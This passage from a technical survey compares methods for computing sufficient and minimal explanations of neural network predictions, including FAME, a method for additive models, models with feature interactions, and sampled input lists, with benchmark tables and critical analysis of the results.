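Their greedy method frees features in order of increasing share, starting with feature 3 and then feature 1. Together, these two features use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, so feature 2 stays fixed.

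Finding the largest set that fits all the budgets is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard with three or more classes. In a single round, the greedy method was 9 to 13 times as fast as an exact solver and left explanations only 6 to 9 features longer on average.

The linear function has to hold for every input that the freed features allow, but the program must compute it before choosing which features to free. If it lets all of them vary, the function is often so loose that b_i is already above zero, and no feature fits the budget. Boumazouza and colleagues instead compute the function over the region where at most m features, whichever they are, differ from the original input. If the program then frees no more than m features, every input they allow lies in this region. The program tries different values of m, keeps the largest batch, and recalculates the function with that batch free and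 up to m others varying. When no further batch fits, it tests the remaining features with the same kind of bound.

FAME keeps a feature if the bound is inconclusive, even though freeing it may be safe, so loose bounds make the explanation longer. A longer time limit would not help, because the bound calculation has already finished. The result is always sufficient, but it is minimal only in that this bounding method can't show that freeing any other single feature is safe.

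Boumazouza and colleagues use "distance to minimality" for two numbers that can differ greatly. One is the number of features that their attacks leave unsettled, which the table lists as possibly superfluous. The other is the number of features that a final run of VeriX+ removes.

| Network | VeriX+ alone: size (seconds) | FAME: size (seconds) | Possibly superfluous | FAME, then VeriX+: size (total seconds) |
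|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (13.9) | 225 (8.8) | 44 | 224 (13.7) |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (56.7) | 122 (5.6) | 104 | 114 (33.8) |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2) | 333 (5.3) | 12 | 333 (9.3) |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0) | 322 (7.4) | 220 | 322 (138.1) |

VeriX+ removed the most features on the convolutional network for digits, about nine on average. Most of the features that the attacks left unsettled therefore probably had to stay. Timeouts are unlikely to explain the few removals, even though VeriX+ also keeps a feature when a query is undecided. Boumazouza and colleagues list only 20 ReLUs in each of the four networks, few enough for Marabou to settle most queries.

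FAME alone was 1.6 to 25 times as fast as VeriX+ alone. Including the final VeriX+ run makes the comparison fairer for minimal explanations, and the speedup then ranged from almost nothing to six times. FAME's explanations were sometimes larger, by 6% for the fully connected sign network. On that network, a single greedy round left an average of 243 features, while repeated rounds left 333. Further rounds can only free more features, so the two averages may cover different images or settings.

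ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers for small photographs, is closer to the sizes at which complete verifiers fail. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently timed out or ran out of memory on it. One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes on a large graphics card. The full program should free at least as many, because its last step can't undo earlier ones, but Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241. The explanations therefore contain between 53% and 76% of the image, depending on which average is right, and no one has measured how many of those pixels are necessary.

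### Networks that add up one-input components

Finding a smallest explanation is hard in a general network because features can interact. A *neural additive model* prevents this by giving each feature i its own small network f_i. Its score is a constant plus the sum f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + ... over all features. With two classes, it predicts class 1 if the score is at least zero. Bassan and colleagues show how to find a smallest explanation of such a model with few queries.

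Suppose the score for an input is 6, and let the *drop* of a feature be the most that changing it can lower the score. The features don't interact, so the most that changing several of them can lower the score is the sum of their drops. A set of features is safe to free exactly when its drops add up to no more than 6.

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

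The program frees the features with the smallest drops first, so that it can free as many as possible. The drops for A, B and C add up to 5.5, so all three can be free, and the smallest explanation is {D}. A deletion loop that began with D would free it and then have to keep the rest, because adding even A's drop would raise the total to 6.5. It would return {A, B, C}, which is minimal but three times as large.

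The program usually can't calculate a drop exactly, but it only needs to put the features in order. For each feature, it keeps an interval that contains the lowest value of f_i and halves it by querying the verifier about the midpoint. It stops when the intervals for different features no longer overlap. Starting from an interval of width 10, it takes about seven halvings to separate two drops that differ by 0.1. Each query involves a small network with one input, and queries for different features can run in parallel.

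Once it has the order, the program uses binary search to find how many features can be free. Each step of the search is a query about the whole model, and twenty features need about five queries. In an arbitrary order, the binary search would not reliably give even a minimal explanation.

The total number of one-input queries still grows with the number of features, so the waiting time is logarithmic only if each feature has its own processor. Even then, two nearly equal drops can take many halvings to separate. For ReLU networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of queries is at most linear in the length of the model's description, even if drops are equal, whereas a general network may require exponentially many.

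They compared the method with two deletion loops, one that took the features in their listed order and one that tried the least sensitive features first. All three used α,β-CROWN as the verifier.

| Dataset | New method: size (seconds) | Listed order: size (seconds) | Sensitivity order: size (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36) | 16.6 (635) | 16.3 (637) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133) | 12.4 (474) | 3.8 (408) |
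| FICO HELOC | 5.6 (318) | 15.6 (146) | 9.5 (250) |

The new method was 3 to 18 times as fast on the first two datasets but slower than both loops on HELOC, a dataset of credit applications. On the Credit data, the loop with the sensitivity order found explanations that were, on average, within a tenth of a feature of the smallest size. How much smaller the new method's explanations are therefore depends heavily on how good the loop's order is.

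The explanation is guaranteed to be the smallest only if the verifier decides every query. If the verifier times out on a one-input component, the program may be unable to order two features and could keep the wrong one. A final query on the whole model can still prove that the chosen set is sufficient.

### Interactions make the problem hard again

A purely additive model can't represent a rule such as "a high income matters only if debts are low". Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models whose components may take several features as input in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*. They prove that finding a smallest explanation for these models is Σ2P-hard, as it is for general networks, even if no component takes more than a fixed number of inputs.

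Their proof turns a logical formula into such a model. The formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "(p and not q) or (q and r)". Each condition becomes a component that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model adds up the outputs and subtracts one half, so its score is positive exactly when at least one condition holds. Finding a smallest explanation of the model then solves a problem about the formula that was already known to be Σ2P-hard.

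Ordering the features no longer works, because the effect of freeing one can depend on which others are free. Refaeli and colleagues recover an efficient method by demanding more of an explanation. They call a set *strongly sufficient* if the prediction stays safe even when each component may choose its own value for a freed feature that it shares with other components. Their example has two components that both use feature x2, and only x2 is free:

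| Value of x2 | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 for any value of x2, so fixing the other features is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because x2 could be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second, giving −4. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

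In return, the worst drop in the score is again a sum, with one term per component. The program has to bound each component's drop for every set of its features that could be free. A model with 20 features and a component for every feature and every pair has 590 such cases, each a query about a network with one or two inputs. An integer programming solver then picks the smallest set of features for which the remaining drops total no more than the score.

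The program solves this selection problem twice, once with the highest possible drops and once with the lowest. If both answers have the same number of features, the answer from the high drops is a smallest strongly sufficient set. Otherwise the program narrows the bounds and tries again, for a number of rounds that grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description. An interrupted run is still useful, because the answer from the high drops is always sufficient and the answer from the low drops gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest strongly sufficient set.

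If the interactions are sparse, the program can avoid the stricter definition by merging all components that share features, directly or through a chain of others, into one block. Different blocks then share no features, so the disagreement over x2 can't arise, and the same method finds a true smallest explanation. It can also find a smallest contrastive explanation, which isn't possible under the stricter definition because a change that uses two values for the same feature may not correspond to any input. Each block must stay small because a block of s features has 2^s possible sets of free features.

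Refaeli and colleagues tested sparse models with pairwise interactions on nine datasets, with ε = 0.1. For the deletion loop, the table gives the better of two averages, one for each feature order. Explanation sizes are percentages of the number of features.

| Dataset | Accuracy | New method: size | Deletion loop: size | New method: seconds | Deletion loop: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.5% | 19.5% | 23.7% | 867 | 1,070 |
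| Bike Sharing | 91.6% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 243 | 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 98.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 46 | 166 |
| California Housing | 87.8% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 50 | 10 |
| COMPAS | 68.0% | 19.7% | 23.7% | 40 | 168 |
| Diabetes | 72.7% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 69 | 59 |
| German Credit | 72.5% | 31.3% | 54.8% | 216 | 1,620 |
| Heart Disease | 85.3% | 18.9% | 24.5% | 183 | 921 |
| HELOC | 74.1% | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 | 2,991 |

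The new method gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets, as the theory predicts, but on three the difference was less than one percentage point. It was faster on seven of the nine. Refaeli and colleagues name California Housing as the only exception, but the loop with the sensitivity order was also faster on Diabetes.

They also tested models with a component for every pair of features, using the stricter definition. The new method was faster on eight datasets but gave the smallest average explanation on only four. On COMPAS its explanations contained 50.6% of the features, compared with 39.9% for the better deletion loop. On HELOC they contained 38.4%, compared with 72.0%, but the deletion loops there averaged almost exactly 3,600 seconds, which suggests that most runs hit a one-hour limit and returned sets they had not finished shrinking.

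Making the models sparse reduced accuracy on only two datasets, by about one percentage point at most, compared with models that included all pairs. Refaeli and colleagues report that models with interactions are more accurate than purely additive ones. On Bike Sharing, raising the number of features per component from two to four increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The method solved every input with up to three features per component, but finishing became much harder with four, when blocks could have six features.

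### Checking a list of inputs instead of a region

The most drastic way to speed up queries is to replace the perturbation set with a finite list of inputs whose predictions are already known. Instead of calling a verifier, a robustness query then searches the list for an input that matches the original on all the fixed features but has a different prediction. With 10,000 inputs of 20 features each, this takes at most 200,000 comparisons, and the query always ends with an answer. The method works for any classifier because it uses only the predictions.

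Hitting-set duality holds for any fixed region, including the list. For each listed input of another class, the program records which features differ from the original input. The recorded sets that contain no other recorded set are the contrastive explanations, and their minimal hitting sets are the minimal explanations. Listing all the minimal explanations can still take exponential time, but none of that time is spent on queries about the network.

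The guarantee covers only the inputs on the list. Suppose that, for the rule list and the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the list contains two inputs with the prediction plus, (0, 1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). They differ from the original in features {1, 3, 4, 5} and {2, 3}, respectively. The minimal hitting sets are {3}, {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}. The first two are true explanations. The other two appear to be explanations only because the list omits (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), which gets plus even though features 2, 4 and 5 keep their values.

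A timeout makes the deletion loop keep features it could have freed, so the set is too large but still sufficient. When the list is missing an input, the program instead frees features it should have kept, and the set may be too small to guarantee the prediction.

The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. If each fixed pixel rules out half of the remaining images of other classes, 16 pixels are enough to rule out all 60,000 images in a list. The explanation would be short because few listed images resemble the original, even if a small change to the other pixels could flip the prediction.

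Bassan and colleagues measured how often sampling leads to such errors. In their method for additive models, they replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, then checked the resulting explanations with α,β-CROWN.

| Dataset | Method | Size | Seconds | Share that is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | verifier | 3.8 | 132.7 | 100% |
| Credit | samples | 2.7 | 5.1 | 31% |
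| FICO HELOC | verifier | 5.6 | 317.9 | 100% |
| FICO HELOC | samples | 3.0 | 6.9 | 25% |

Sampling was 26 to 46 times as fast and gave shorter explanations, but more than two-thirds of the explanations failed the check. Most of the errors probably came from queries about the whole model. A thousand points cover a one-input component closely, but with ten free features, even two values per feature give 1,024 combinations, more than a thousand points can cover.

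These samples came from a continuous region, so a missed point between them counts as an error. No point can be missed if the list contains every input that can occur. For example, a list of actual word replacements would exclude the points in a nearest-neighbour box that match no word. But it would have to contain every combination of replacements, and all but the shortest texts have far too many to list.

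An incomplete list of inputs can still help a program that uses a verifier. Any listed input that lies in the perturbation set and belongs to another class is a genuine counterexample. Before the first query, the program can therefore give the implicit hitting set loop the features that input changes as a set to hit.
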